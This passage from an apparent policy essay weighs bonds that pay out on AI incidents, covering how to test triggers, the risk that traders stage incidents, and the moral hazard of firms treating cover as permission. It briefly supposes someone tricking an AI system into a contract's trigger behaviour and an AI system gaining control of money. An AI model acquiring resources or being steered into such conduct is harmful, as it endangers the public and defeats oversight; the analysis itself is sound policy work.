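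Bond designers could test a proposed trigger before selling the bonds by giving several independent firms records of past AI incidents and asking each firm which incidents would have met the trigger. If the firms disagreed about the Hugging Face breach, for example, investors and victims would probably disagree about a bigger disaster.

Some traders might want an incident to happen. A fund that hedged its bonds by betting against technology shares could bet so much that it would profit from a disaster, for example by losing $50 million on the bonds but making $200 million on the bet. It might then spread false alarms, or pay someone to trick an AI system into the behaviour that the contract describes. Bondholders who had made no such bet would instead be tempted to keep a real incident quiet.

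People can already bet against AI companies' shares, so this danger already exists. The bonds would make it worse if the trigger were cheap and easy to stage, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of money. Requiring proof of serious harm would make manipulation harder but would slow payouts. Regulators could also make large traders disclose their positions, and could examine trading in the days before past AI incidents for signs that someone knew about them in advance.

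### Paying for permission

A company that pays for cover may come to feel that it has bought the right to take the risk. Its executives could tell the board that investors had examined the danger and accepted it for $10 million a year. But investors accept only the possible loss of their principal, and most of the harm from a large catastrophe would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

Supporters can reply that developers already take these risks without paying anything in advance, so a bond would at least add a cost and an outside examination. This is convincing if the bond is added to safety rules, but much less so if lawmakers accept it as a substitute for them. In Texas the bond was an addition, and a producer that had one still had to obey the environmental rules and plug its wells.

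A regulator could introduce a bond requirement without relaxing any other rule, and ask developers to record why they released each new model. If developers began citing their financial cover as a reason to accept dangers they would previously have fixed, the critics would be right.
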